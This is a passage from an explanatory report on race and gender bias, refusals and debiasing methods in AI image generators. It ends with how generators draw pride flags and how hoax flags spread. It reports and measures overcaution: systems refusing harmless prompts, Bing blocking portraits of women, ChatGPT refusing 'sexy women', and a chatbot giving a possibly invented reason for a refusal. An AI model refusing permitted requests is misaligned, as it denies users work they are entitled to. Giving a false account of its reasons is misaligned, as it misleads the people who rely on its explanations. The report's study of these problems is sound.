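| Black woman and her Asian friend | Thorbecke | Two Black women |
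| Black Jewish man and his Asian wife | Thorbecke | Accurate |
| Interracial couple | Thorbecke | "This image can't be generated" |

In every wrong picture listed here, both people had the race that the prompt named first. This looks like an inability to keep two descriptions separate, much like the DALL·E 3 picture in which a guitarist's ethnicity seemed to change the violinist's. Neither journalist quotes a prompt that names the white person first, so these examples don't show whether "white" spreads to the second person in the same way.

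The tool clearly refused only the last request in the table, although The Verge said in its subheading that the tool "refused", and Nover repeated the word in *AI struggles with gender and race*.

### Refusal or inability?

On April 4, the day after the first report, Sato tried again and got only the error message "Looks like something went wrong." According to The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024), the prompts "Asian woman smiling", "Latino man in suit" and "African American man in suit" also failed. About 40 minutes later, simple prompts such as "Asian man" worked again, but "Asian man and white woman" still produced two Asian people. NextShark's *Meta's AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* reports that by April 10 the tool could generate an Asian man with a white woman, though some prompts still failed. Meta never explained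 the errors to The Verge, and it referred CNN to an older blog post about reducing bias.

Meta may have blocked words for race while it worked on a fix, or the service may have failed temporarily. A limit on Sato's account is an unlikely cause, because a colleague got the same error. Sato doesn't mention trying "man in suit", with no race named. If that prompt had worked while "Asian man in suit" failed, a filter on identity words would be the likely explanation.

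Some systems make it easier to tell a rejected prompt from a rejected picture. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used DALL·E 3, showed a "Content warning" when it rejected a prompt and "Unsafe image content detected" when it rejected a picture after generation had begun, according to Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023). Meta's message could have meant either of these or something else.

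An image generator can also refuse a request without telling the user, by producing a different picture. OpenAI had ChatGPT remove the names of public figures from prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, so a user who asked for a politician might get a picture of a stranger. When a classifier flagged a finished picture as too sexual, the system ran the prompt again with a setting that steered the new picture away from whatever had triggered the classifier. There is no evidence that Meta did anything similar with race, but its users would have had no way to tell if it had.

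Repeating a prompt helps a little to show whether a model has trouble producing an image or a filter is blocking it. A model that has trouble with a request will probably succeed occasionally, as Meta's did, whereas a prompt containing a banned word should fail every time. But occasional success doesn't rule out a filter, since one that checks each picture separately can also let some through.

### How filters on training data leave groups out

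OpenAI removed sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data so that the model wouldn't draw them. The filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the data but "man" only 6% less frequent, according to The Decoder. The unfiltered model had drawn more men than women for "a CEO", and the filtered one drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts and that the classifiers that chose what to remove were themselves biased.

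If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of their combined uses afterwards. An overall shortage of women therefore can't explain why generated CEOs are nearly always male. The filter may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have exaggerated a small change.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training pictures and added narrower ones for particular problems, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. The model also learned from more sexual material, which made the checks on finished pictures more important. On one of OpenAI's tests, the final version of the classifier for sexual content caught 88.1% of the pictures it should have. It wrongly flagged 10.4%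 of the harmless ones, while an early version wrongly flagged 22.3%. OpenAI doesn't give separate error rates for pictures of women and men.

Those rates matter because a check on the output can exclude the same people as a filter on the training data. AIPressRoom's *Bing's AI Refuses to Generate Photorealistic Images of Women, Saying They're "Unsafe"* describes a test in which Bing drew a "photorealistic image of a man" but blocked the same request for a woman. Bing showed the message it used for rejected pictures, so the system had apparently accepted the word "woman". DALL·E 3 may have drawn something sexual without being asked, which OpenAI acknowledges early versions sometimes did, especially with women, or the classifier may have flagged an ordinary portrait. Bing didn't display the blocked picture, so the user couldn't tell which had happened.

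Filters unrelated to safety can have similar effects. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a common filter for selecting "high-quality" training data, which keeps a picture and its caption only if CLIP rates them as similar enough. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from the web and kept the top 30%.

Hong and colleagues then used Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 pictures with one detectable face each. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of men and boys than of women and girls. Afterwards there were 63.9% more, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. They call this "exclusion amplification", because a group that was already underrepresented lost more of its pictures. The filter also removed captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than those with other identity words, and it favoured English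 text and websites from Western countries.

Some results don't fit that pattern. The filter removed Asian faces most often, followed by white, Latino and Black faces. Among people under 20, it removed more of the male pictures than the female ones.

The study also can't show that the filter rejects a picture because the person in it is gay. Pictures of some groups may come more often from websites with poor captions. Whatever the cause, a generator trained on the remaining pairs has fewer examples of what "lesbian" means. Developers used the same kind of filter to build the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, but Hong and colleagues didn't train a generator to measure the effect on its pictures.

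A safety filter had removed some material before this one ran. The study doesn't measure whom that earlier filter excluded, but it did find sexually explicit captions that it had missed. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that hate-speech detectors are more likely to label African Americans' writing as offensive. A safety filter can therefore exclude harmless material about a group and still miss some of what it is supposed to catch.

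### A benchmark of harmless prompts

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures over-refusal with 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. A language model wrote the prompts in nine categories, including privacy, violence and discrimination, and removed any it judged harmful, and people checked a sample. The researchers also wrote harmful versions of some prompts, because a system that refuses nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.

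An early idea for the discrimination category depicted Buddhists as unable to walk through walls. It was too abstract to draw, so the model added a monk who hits a brick wall and leaves a chalk outline of his body. Some Buddhists might find that insulting, and the researchers accept that there is no universal definition of a harmless prompt.

The table shows how often each system refused prompts in this category.

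| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 1.0% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 13.0% | 23.2% |
| DALL·E 3, web version | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 34.5% | 58.8% |

These figures overstate refusals in ordinary use, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse, but they are more useful for comparisons. The web version of DALL·E 3 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as the developer interface did, which suggests that refusals depend heavily on the filters OpenAI puts around the model. The developer interface refused harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates. With about 200 prompts of each kind, the gap between 11% and 16% could be due to chance.

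Across all the categories, systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 is perfect). But a better filter can improve both measures at once. Averaged over the nine categories, DALL·E 3's developer interface refused fewer harmless prompts than Flux (18.5% against 35.9%) and responded safely to more harmful ones (67.4% against 62.2%).

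OVERT counts a response as a refusal if the system returns no image or a fully masked one. By this definition, Meta's tool would not have been refusing when it drew two Asian people in response to every request for a mixed couple, but the errors it returned the next day would count as refusals.

The benchmark also can't show whether systems refuse some identity words more often than others, since it doesn't put different labels into the same sentence. If a generator refused 5% of harmless prompts about Christians and 10% of those about Muslims (invented rates), a test that swapped labels this way would need about 430 prompts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

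### OpenAI's change of policy in March 2025

When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it also relaxed its rules. In a blog post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at the company, describes a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. Jang argues that an AI company's staff can't foresee all the good uses of a tool and shouldn't decide what everyone else may create. Broad bans feel safe to the people who write them, partly because nobody sees the harmless pictures they prevent.

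Jang says the model used to refuse requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier", which unintentionally implied that such features were offensive in themselves. The same objection applies to refusing to draw someone with bipolar disorder. A ban on changing ethnic features also stops people from correcting a generator's mistakes, such as when a user asks for a mixed-race couple and gets two Asian people.

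The new generator fulfilled requests of this kind when TechCrunch tried them. Willison (2025) welcomed the change in a link post with the same title as Jang's. A few years earlier, he had felt that San Francisco's cultural values "were being pushed on the entire world".

OpenAI's new rule on hateful symbols allows them in critical, educational or otherwise neutral contexts, as long as the user doesn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. For example, a teacher can ask for a swastika on a Nazi banner for a history lesson. A ban on the symbol would also affect Hindus and Buddhists, who have used swastikas in religious art for many centuries. OpenAI applies stricter protections to users it believes are under 18.

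Critics replied that looser rules make harmful pictures easier to produce. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) warned that a more powerful and less censored tool would worsen the problem of deepfakes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* reported that the new rules allowed pictures that may reinforce stereotypes.

The new generator could also edit photographs, which strengthens the critics' case. Someone could mock a colleague by uploading their photo and asking for a heavier body or exaggerated eyes. OpenAI concedes that users may find ways to bully people that only the victim would recognise. A filter can't detect this from the wording of a request, because someone could use the same words to correct a badly drawn portrait. Pictures of hateful symbols pose a related problem, since anyone can crop one made for a history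 lesson and post it as propaganda.

Jang's argument is much more convincing for invented people than for photographs of real ones, and a deployer could set different rules for the two. The older approach didn't work well for symbols either. Bing refused prompts containing "Hitler" or "Auschwitz", which would block many uses in history lessons, and Bellingcat still found users of the forum 4chan abusing the tool.

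A more permissive rule doesn't guarantee that the system will follow it. NDTV reported that soon after ChatGPT's new image generator launched, it would draw "sexy men" but refused "sexy women" on policy grounds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a bug and said the request should be allowed. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's New Image Generator Faces Backlash for 'Sexy Men Only' Bug*, ChatGPT attributed the difference to concerns about the objectification of women. That may not be the real cause, since chatbots can invent plausible reasons for what they do.

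### What refusals prevent and what they cost

OpenAI also reported its tests of 4o by type of content, first with only the filters and then with the chat model's refusals added.

| Test conversations | Safe results, filters only | Safe results, with refusals | Allowed requests fulfilled, filters only | Allowed requests fulfilled, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful, from human testers | 91.4% | 95.2% | 91.7% | 79.5% |
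| Violent, abusive or hateful, generated automatically | 95.9% | 96.8% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| Erotic, from human testers | 97.1% | 97.9% | 91.2% | 88.4% |

In the first row, refusals cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised the share of allowed requests that failed from 8.3% to 20.5%. If both rates apply to the same number of requests, the system refused about three more harmless requests for each unsafe result it prevented. That may be worthwhile if the unsafe picture is recruitment material for an extremist group, but not if it is a battle scene with slightly too much blood. For the automatically generated conversations, the same calculation gives between seven and eight harmless requests refused per unsafe result prevented.

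Most users will see far fewer refusals than this, as OpenAI's results for realistic prompts showed. The figures also combine hate with violence and self-harm, so they don't show how often OpenAI's system refused a harmless request because it named a group.

The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports results for hateful content separately. OpenAI gave each model prompts designed to produce hateful pictures and recorded whether it drew a safe picture, blocked the request or showed an unsafe picture. The previous version, Images 2.0, drew safe pictures for 82.7% of the prompts and blocked 16.9%. The two new models drew safe pictures for 87.7% and 89.5%, and blocked 11.9% and 10.1%. All three showed unsafe pictures for 0.36% of the prompts. That rate could come from a single picture in about 280 prompts, so the identical rates are weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

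Fewer blocks might mean that the new models are better at finding an acceptable way to answer a prompt. But every prompt in the test was meant to break the rules, so the test doesn't measure how often the models refuse acceptable prompts, and the card gives no over-refusal rate. A system that blocked every prompt containing the word "Muslim" would not score any worse on this test for doing so. The missing rate also matters for sexual content, where the new models blocked 89.1% and 84.5% of the test prompts. If the classifier makes more mistakes on pictures of women, as the Bing test suggests an earlier one may have done, these results wouldn't show it. OpenAI published over-refusal rates for 4o in 2025, so it has a way to measure them.

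## Research methods that change whom a model draws

Three methods from 2023 intervene in the image model itself, which prompt rewriting and refusals leave unchanged. Later research builds on these methods or tests them. Fair Diffusion steers each picture while the model is making it. Distribution-matching fine-tuning adjusts the model until its pictures match a chosen mix of people. Unified Concept Editing recalculates the weights that connect words to visual features. Their developers tested all three on the open model Stable Diffusion. Only the company that runs a commercial generator could apply them to it.

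### Fair Diffusion

Ordinary guidance already pushes the picture towards the prompt at every step. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, add a second push. In simplified form, the model uses this noise prediction at each step:

u + s(p − u) + d × k(f − m)

Here *u* is the prediction without a prompt, *p* the prediction for the user's prompt, *f* the one for "female person" and *m* the one for "male person". The numbers *s* and *k* set the strength of the two pushes. The system randomly sets *d* to +1 or −1 for each picture, with equal chances, so half the pictures move towards a woman and half towards a man. A deployer can change the odds to aim for 70% women instead. A lookup table lists the prompts that need steering, such as prompts for firefighters.

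The main test aimed for equal shares of women and men, within four percentage points. The researchers generated 250 pictures for each of about 150 occupations and grouped the occupations by whether the training data showed mostly men or mostly women in them. With Fair Diffusion, the median share of women was between 46% and 54% in both groups. Some occupations still fell outside that range, and the median doesn't show how many. The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), also reports balancing three age groups and getting similar results for gender on three other image models.

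Because the method steers each image independently, it balances large sets better than small ones. Even if the steering always works, a user who generates four pictures of a firefighter will get four people of the same gender one time in eight.

In the published examples, the background and pose stay much the same when the person's gender changes. The researchers kept the steering fairly weak to achieve this, since stronger steering changes more of the picture. The method also depends on what the model learned in training. Stable Diffusion seemed to have learned little about "non-binary", and steering towards "gay" often produced male couples.

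The gender tests used prompts that named no gender. If a lookup table matches on the word "firefighter" alone, the system will also steer "a female firefighter", and half the time it will steer away from the woman the user asked for. A deployer would need to exempt prompts that name a gender.

### Fine-tuning on batches of pictures

A lookup table works only for the occupations it lists. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) therefore train the model on 1,000 occupations and test it on 50 others. In the main version, they leave the image network unchanged and train a small set of weights added to the text encoder.

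The model first draws a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each shows a woman. The method then imagines drawing one label per picture from the target mix and assigning the labels so that the pictures have to change as little as possible. Averaging over all possible draws gives the chance that each picture should show a woman. If one label has a chance of at least 80%, it becomes the picture's target. The loss is

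L = (1/N) × Σ −ln(probability the classifier gives to the target),

summed over the pictures that have a target, where *N* is the size of the batch.

Suppose a batch of ten pictures shows eight men and two women, and the target is 50/50. The classifier's probabilities below are invented, and the rest of the example is worked out from them.

| Picture | Classifier's probability of a woman | Chance it should show a woman | Target | Loss |
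|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.95 | 99.9% | Woman | 0.05 |
| Woman 2 | 0.90 | 98.9% | Woman | 0.11 |
| Man 1 | 0.20 | 94.5% | Woman | 1.61 |
| Man 2 | 0.10 | 82.8% | Woman | 2.30 |
| Man 3 | 0.08 | 62.3% | None | 0 |
| Man 4 | 0.06 | 37.7% | None | 0 |
| Men 5 to 8 | 0.05 to 0.02 | 17.2% to 0.1% | Man | 0.05 to 0.02 |

The average loss is 0.42, and more than 90% of it comes from the first two men. Training therefore pushes the model to change the two men the classifier rates as most like women into women. It doesn't push for a third because a sample of ten from an even mix often contains only four women. With the batch of 24 that Shen and colleagues used for gender, training doesn't push for any change when the batch has 10 to 14 women.

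To limit damage to the pictures, one further penalty keeps each picture similar to what the original model would have drawn from the same starting noise, and another keeps faces close to real ones. Learning from finished pictures also requires tracing each error back through about 20 denoising steps. The exact calculation fails because the effects of the steps multiply and grow uncontrollably, so the researchers treat the steps as independent.

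The gender bias score is the difference between the shares of men and women for each occupation, averaged over the 50 test occupations. Fine-tuning for gender reduced it from 0.67, a split of about 84 to 16, to 0.23, or about 62 to 38. Even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10, since 60 pictures per occupation rarely split exactly in half. Training for gender and race together lowered the gender score further, to 0.16, and cut the race score from 0.42 to 0.09. With four racial groups, the worst possible score is 0.5, so the original model was close to drawing a single group. Training for race alone left the gender score at 0.74, slightly worse than the original.

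The target can also be an uneven split. In another test, Shen and colleagues aimed for 25% older people in every occupation and got 24.8% on average, while keeping gender and race balanced.

The researchers ran 19 prompts written by real users to check whether the training had made the model's pictures worse. Some faces had unnatural textures, some cartoons became noisier, and the rapper Snoop Dogg looked less like himself. These findings rest on the lead author's judgement of a few pictures, and the original model also made unnatural ones. A prompt for a painting of a woman still produced only women. The new pictures included more Asian women but not more Black or Indian women, so the effect carried over only partly to a prompt unlike those used in training. Where the effect does carry over, it could also wrongly change who is drawn as a medieval pope, the kind of error that DoFaiR measures.

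### Unified Concept Editing

Fine-tuning for gender took about 48 hours on eight powerful processors. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces training with a formula that takes less than a minute to calculate, although finding the right inputs takes longer.

Their method, UCE, edits the layers in which the image network reads the prompt. There, a table of weights, *W*, turns the embedding of each word, *c*, into visual features, *Wc*. To balance "doctor", the method sets new target features:

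v = W_old(c_doctor + α₁c_male + α₂c_female)

The two αs control how far "doctor" moves towards each gender. The starting noise still decides whether a particular picture shows a man or a woman, but the edit changes how often each one wins. The method then looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ |Wc − v|² over the edited words + Σ |Wc − W_old c|² over the words to preserve

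The first part pulls the edited words towards their targets, and the second holds other words in place. Like fitting a line by least squares, this problem has an exact solution:

W = (Σ vcᵀ + Σ W_old ccᵀ)(Σ ccᵀ + Σ ccᵀ)⁻¹

In each bracket, the first sum covers the edited words and the second the preserved ones.

The system finds the αs by trial and error, because the formula doesn't supply them. It generates test pictures, uses CLIP to count the men and women in them, adjusts the αs and recalculates the weights. Once a profession is within five points of its target, the system adds it to the preserved words so that later edits don't disturb it.

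The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.67 to 0.22 across 35 professions. For librarians it fell from 0.86 to 0.07, and for doctors from 0.78 to 0.20. An average of 0.22 is still 11 percentage points away from 50%, which is more than the stopping rule allows. This may be because there were too few test pictures, or because later edits disturbed earlier ones after all.

When there are two genders and the target is 50/50, Gandikota and colleagues' deviation equals Shen and colleagues' bias score, so the two papers' results can go in one table.

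| Method | Tested on | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, its developers' test | 35 edited professions | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| UCE, Shen and colleagues' test | 50 occupations, mostly unedited | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuning for gender | 50 occupations not used in training | 0.67 | 0.23 |

UCE seems to work well for the words it edits but has little effect on others. The classifiers and prompts also differed, so the change in occupations may not explain the whole gap between 0.22 and 0.59.

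The main measurements of image quality come from another use of UCE, erasing artists' styles. Erasing 100 artists barely affected quality, while erasing 500 badly damaged the model. Balancing hundreds of words might cause similar damage, though it changes the weights in a different way. Pushing "librarian" towards men might also weaken the request for a woman in "a female librarian", since that prompt contains the edited word, but the main experiments don't test this.

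### Automated prompt search

Most tests of these methods use short, fixed prompts. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, first released in December 2025, look for ordinary-sounding prompts that bring the skew back. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece without mentioning gender. Classifiers read the image model's internal activity and estimate whether the resulting picture would show a man. The search keeps the wordings that score highest on

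ln(probability of the prompt) + λ × ln(average probability of a man).

The first term favours natural language, and λ sets how strongly the search pushes for men. The researchers discarded prompts that revealed the gender and generated ten pictures from each remaining prompt. They tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version fine-tuned with Shen and colleagues' method, and a version with DiffLens, a 2025 method that adjusts the model's internal features during image generation.

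| Prompts | Men, original model | Men, fine-tuned model | Men, DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed occupation template | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Written by a language model told to favour men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Found by the search for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The search still uncovers bias in the fine-tuned model. The original model's 53% looks balanced only because the occupations it draws as mostly male and mostly female cancel out. The fine-tuned model's 49% reflects a real improvement on such prompts, but that improvement weakens with richer descriptions. The difference between 73% and 76% is within the margin of error, so the sophisticated search found little bias in this model beyond what a simple instruction to a language model found.

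The fine-tuning also held up in one direction, as a search for prompts that produce women yielded only 42% women, fewer than the template did. The white share rose from 28% with the template to 48% with ordinary prompts written by a language model, but the search for prompts that produce white people reached only 40%. These figures come from Shen and colleagues' own classifier, whose "white" category includes Middle Eastern and Latino people.

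Not all the prompts that Plitsis and colleagues found are clearly neutral. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. That shift is hard to defend because concentration has nothing to do with gender. "Ethereally beautiful", which made 84% of artists women, is closer to a gendered description, and some users may expect it to produce a woman. The researchers searched for bad cases, so their results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

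Plitsis and colleagues didn't test Fair Diffusion or UCE. Fair Diffusion might be less sensitive to wording, because its random draw doesn't depend on the prompt, but a strongly male description could still outweigh a weak adjustment. UCE seems less promising, given its weak result on other occupations.

### Groups, classifiers and targets

All three methods need a list of groups. Friedrich and colleagues write that their definition of fairness requires attributes to be "known, definable, measurable, and separable". Gender roughly meets those conditions if a study counts only men and women, as the main tests of all three methods do.

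They also need a classifier, though at different points. Fine-tuning uses one to train the model, UCE uses one to set its αs, and Fair Diffusion needs one only to check that the steering worked. A model trained against a classifier can learn to make images that the classifier mislabels. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the image network as well as the text encoder, the gender score improved to 0.17, but the classifier labeled some pictures as one gender that looked like the other to a person. For an identity that doesn't show in a face, such as being gay, this training would probably teach the model to add symbols such as rainbow pins.

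A classifier's limits can also change the target. Shen and colleagues' software struggled to distinguish some racial groups, so they merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one of four categories. If each category gets an equal share, those three groups together get 25% of the pictures, the same as Indian people alone. A model could meet this target without drawing any Latino people. Gandikota and colleagues considered automatic race labels too unreliable for measurement, so they judged UCE's racial results by eye.

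Someone still has to choose what mix of people the model should draw. *FairGen* (2025), a later method for steering diffusion models, can maintain any chosen distribution, but its ethics statement says that defining a fair distribution is outside the study's scope. Friedrich and colleagues also decline to recommend a proportion. Smith and colleagues write that Shen and colleagues optimise towards a target without specifying how close the results need to be.

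### How combinations multiply

Shen and colleagues tested eight combinations of two genders and four racial groups, using 160 pictures per occupation, or 20 per combination. Three genders, six racial groups, three age groups, and disabled or not would make 3 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. At 20 pictures each, testing them would take 2,160 pictures per occupation, or 108,000 for the 50 test occupations.

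Their loss would also stop working if it treated 108 combinations as separate groups with equal shares. For gender and race together, they used batches of 32 pictures and lowered the certainty required for a target from 80% to 60%. With 108 groups, any given combination would appear among 32 random labels only about 26% of the time, so no picture could have a target with more than about 26% certainty. The method would discard every picture, and training would do nothing to improve balance. A target could reach 60% only with a batch of at least 99 pictures.

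A developer could balance each list separately, which would require 14 categories (3 + 6 + 3 + 2) instead of 108. But a set of images can have the right numbers of women and of older people while every older person is a man. Shen and colleagues guarded against this by setting the age target within each combination of gender and race. Gandikota and colleagues saw the same problem in Stable Diffusion, where the prompt "a black person" produced men in 48% of pictures and "a native american person" did so in 96%. Adding more Native Americans could therefore add mostly men.

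Fair Diffusion handles combinations of attributes better, because it can pick one item at random from each list without any training. But it needs more computation to generate each image. Ordinary guidance needs two noise predictions per step, and steering towards one description and away from another adds two more for each attribute. Four attributes therefore need ten predictions per step, or about five times the computation, and the adjustments may interfere with one another.

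Representing dozens of identities is harder still, because many of them can overlap. A person can be Nigerian, deaf and bisexual at once. Thirty yes-or-no labels produce 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, so a deployer that wants to represent all 30 has to decide which combinations to show.

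## Sets of identity flags and menus of identities

Pride flags have no official register. Anyone can design one and post it online, and many of the flags in use today began that way. A generator asked for "a poster with every pride flag" can therefore draw only a selection. It has to choose which flags and versions to include and which account of a design to follow, and then draw the stripes correctly.

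### Which flags, and which versions

The rainbow flag has several versions. Gilbert Baker's 1978 original had eight stripes. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, it lost its hot pink stripe because of manufacturing problems and its turquoise stripe because Baker changed the design, leaving six. Philadelphia added black and brown stripes in 2017 to represent communities of colour, and Daniel Quasar's 2018 Progress flag also included the colours of the transgender flag. A poster with only the six-stripe flag may look dated to people who prefer the Progress flag, but including all four versions would use four places for one symbol.

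Lesbian flags vary more. One from 1999 shows a double-headed axe, but the most widely used today has five stripes that run from orange to pink. Nobody has the authority to retire the older design. Most pride flags become semi-official only through continued use, though South Africa has a gay flag that an LGBTQ association has formally registered.

These five flags would make a reasonable first test of a generator:

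| Flag | Stripes from top to bottom | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, six-stripe version | Red, orange, yellow, green, blue, violet | An extra stripe from an older version |
| Transgender | Light blue, pink, white, pink, light blue | Pink and blue swapped |
| Asexual | Black, grey, white, purple | Confusion with the non-binary flag, which shares three of its colours |
| Non-binary | Yellow, white, purple, black | Right colours in the wrong order |
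| Leather | Black, blue, black, blue, white, blue, black, blue, black, with a tilted red heart at the upper left | Too few stripes, or no heart |

The leather flag is also a borderline case for inclusion in a set of identity flags. It represents a subculture rather than a sexual orientation or gender, but Tony DeBlase designed it in 1989 for leather men and women who were already marching in Pride parades.

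A tester should test each flag with two prompts, one giving only its name and one listing its stripes. A model that fails the first and passes the second can draw the flag but hasn't learned its design. Scoring should ignore folds in the cloth and the flag's proportions, because some flags, such as the non-binary flag, have no agreed proportions. A tester would need 59 correct drawings of a flag in a row to rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

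### Whether the stripes come out right

Suppose a generator draws each flag correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It will get all five of these flags right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and all 20 flags in a larger set right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To have a 95% chance of drawing all 20 correctly, it would need to draw each flag correctly about 99.7% of the time.

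Some flags are harder to draw than others, but this barely changes the result. If the generator draws 15 familiar flags correctly 99% of the time and five obscure ones 83% of the time, its average is 95%, and all 20 flags are right on 34% of posters. That share is higher if most of the mistakes fall on a few posters. An average of 95% is itself demanding, since a five-stripe flag reaches it only if each stripe is right 99% of the time.

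No published test seems to measure how accurately generators draw pride flags. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) scored whether and how prominently national flags appeared in 396 generated pictures, but not whether the designs were correct. The nearest evidence is from *LEVI* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten image models on 1,375 prompts with exact requirements for things like counts, positions and order. A picture passed only if it met every requirement. The best model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, passed 58.7% of the tasks, and Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 30.9%.

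One task, an umbrella with panels in a specified colour order, closely resembles a striped flag. Of the five models shown for it, one drew ten panels and two others changed the order of the colours. Ma and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't show how common these mistakes are. The overall pass rates may also be lower than a flag test would give, because the researchers selected the final tasks after seeing the pictures, partly by how easy the tasks had proved. Training data also includes many rainbow flags but probably not this exact umbrella, though obscure pride flags may be closer to the umbrella in this respect.

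National flags are common in training data and have official designs, but generators get them wrong. In July 2026, a Singapore housing estate had to take down AI-generated National Day banners. The Standard's *Singapore removes AI generated National Day banners* reports that one design left out the flag's crescent and five stars, and another smeared them into blobs. Singapore bans the display of a distorted national flag. The same year, a promotional picture for a fight at the White House had a US flag with 48 stars, according to EssentiallySports, and a picture posted by the White House had 11 stripes instead of 13, according to IBTimes UK's *White House Goes Full Jedi with AI Trump Post* (2026). These errors made the news because people noticed them, but fewer people would notice a swapped stripe on the asexual flag.

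A generator can also produce the wrong symbol. In August 2026, the city government of Taichung in Taiwan apologised for AI-made housing posters that contained Chinese national symbols, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Government Poster in Taichung Displays Chinese Symbols, Causing Public Outcry* (2026).

Asking another AI model to check the flags may not help. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to count the stars or stripes on 20 national flags after one had been added or removed. All five had answered correctly for the unaltered flags they were tested on. On the altered flags, they counted the stars correctly 11.8% of the time and the stripes 4.5% of the time. Their wrong answers were usually the number on the real flag. A checker that made this mistake would approve a seven-stripe rainbow flag. The five models are now old, but LEVI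 also relies on an AI judge, and nobody has measured how often that judge agrees with people.

A safer method is to draw the flags with code instead of the image model, as Vo and colleagues did. A chat assistant could do this and paste the flags onto a poster. This would remove nearly all the drawing errors, as long as the assistant has the right colours, but the assistant would still need a list of flags.

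### Hoaxes, merged groups and emblems

A generous list can let in flags that don't belong. The best-documented case began on June 13, 2018, when a Tumblr user posted a striped flag for "minor-attracted persons", a term for adults who are sexually attracted to children. Media Matters' *How the hoax that the LGBTQ community is embracing pedophiles went viral* traces how it spread:

| Date in 2018 | What happened | Facebook engagements |
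|---|---|---|
| Late June | The picture circulates a little on Twitter, Facebook and 4chan | Not counted |
| July 7 | Gay Star News, an LGBTQ site, treats several of those posts as evidence and reports the flag as real | 3,300 |
| July 9 | The Daily Caller, a right-wing site, repeats the story and embeds a tweet from an account with under 1,000 followers | Over 78,000 |
| Afterwards | YourNewsWire, a fake-news site, rewrites The Daily Caller's story | 472,000 |

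Including other copies, the total passed 875,000. Three weeks later, Gay Star News added a note at the bottom of the article calling the flag a hoax, but left the headline unchanged.

Accounts of the flag's origin differ. Media Matters cites the fact-checking site Snopes, which found that the flag came from a "troll experiment". PinkNews' *This flag has nothing to do with the LGBTQ+ community* (2026) treats it as the emblem of a real fringe group and mentions a 2019 interview in which an anonymous member called it common among such groups, though not universally accepted. The flag's origin doesn't matter for a pride poster, because no LGBTQ organisation ever adopted the flag. ABC10 checked the flag pages of two LGBTQ rights groups, the Human Rights Campaign and Outright International, and found it on neither.

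The picture now appears all over the web next to the words "pride flag", including in articles that debunk it, so an image generator that learns from captions, or searches the web before it draws, could pick up the association without the correction. Blocking the flag's colours wouldn't work, because the transgender flag also uses pink, blue and white. In 2023, a viral video used those colours to claim that the Progress flag represented paedophiles. Abels (2023) rated the claim "Pants on Fire" in *The new colors in the progress pride flag represent trans people*.

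Other false entries are easier to make. An orange and black flag for people who call themselves "super straight" spread in March 2021 as part of a campaign to divide LGBTQ people, according to Business Insider's *A social-media trend has people identifying as 'super straight'* (2021). Snopes' *Did the ‘Super Straight’ Trend Originate With Nazis on 4chan?* includes a post showing a version with the lightning-bolt symbol of the Nazi SS. A generator with a rule against hateful symbols might block that version but still draw the plain flag.

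Some invented flags aren't hostile. In December 2022, a user called Translphis uploaded an elaborate new rainbow flag to Wikimedia Commons, a free picture library. The site labelled it "fictitious, proposed, or locally used unofficially". In 2024, right-wing accounts on X presented it as the new official flag, according to PinkNews' *Bigots are raging about a Pride flag that doesn’t even exist* (2024).

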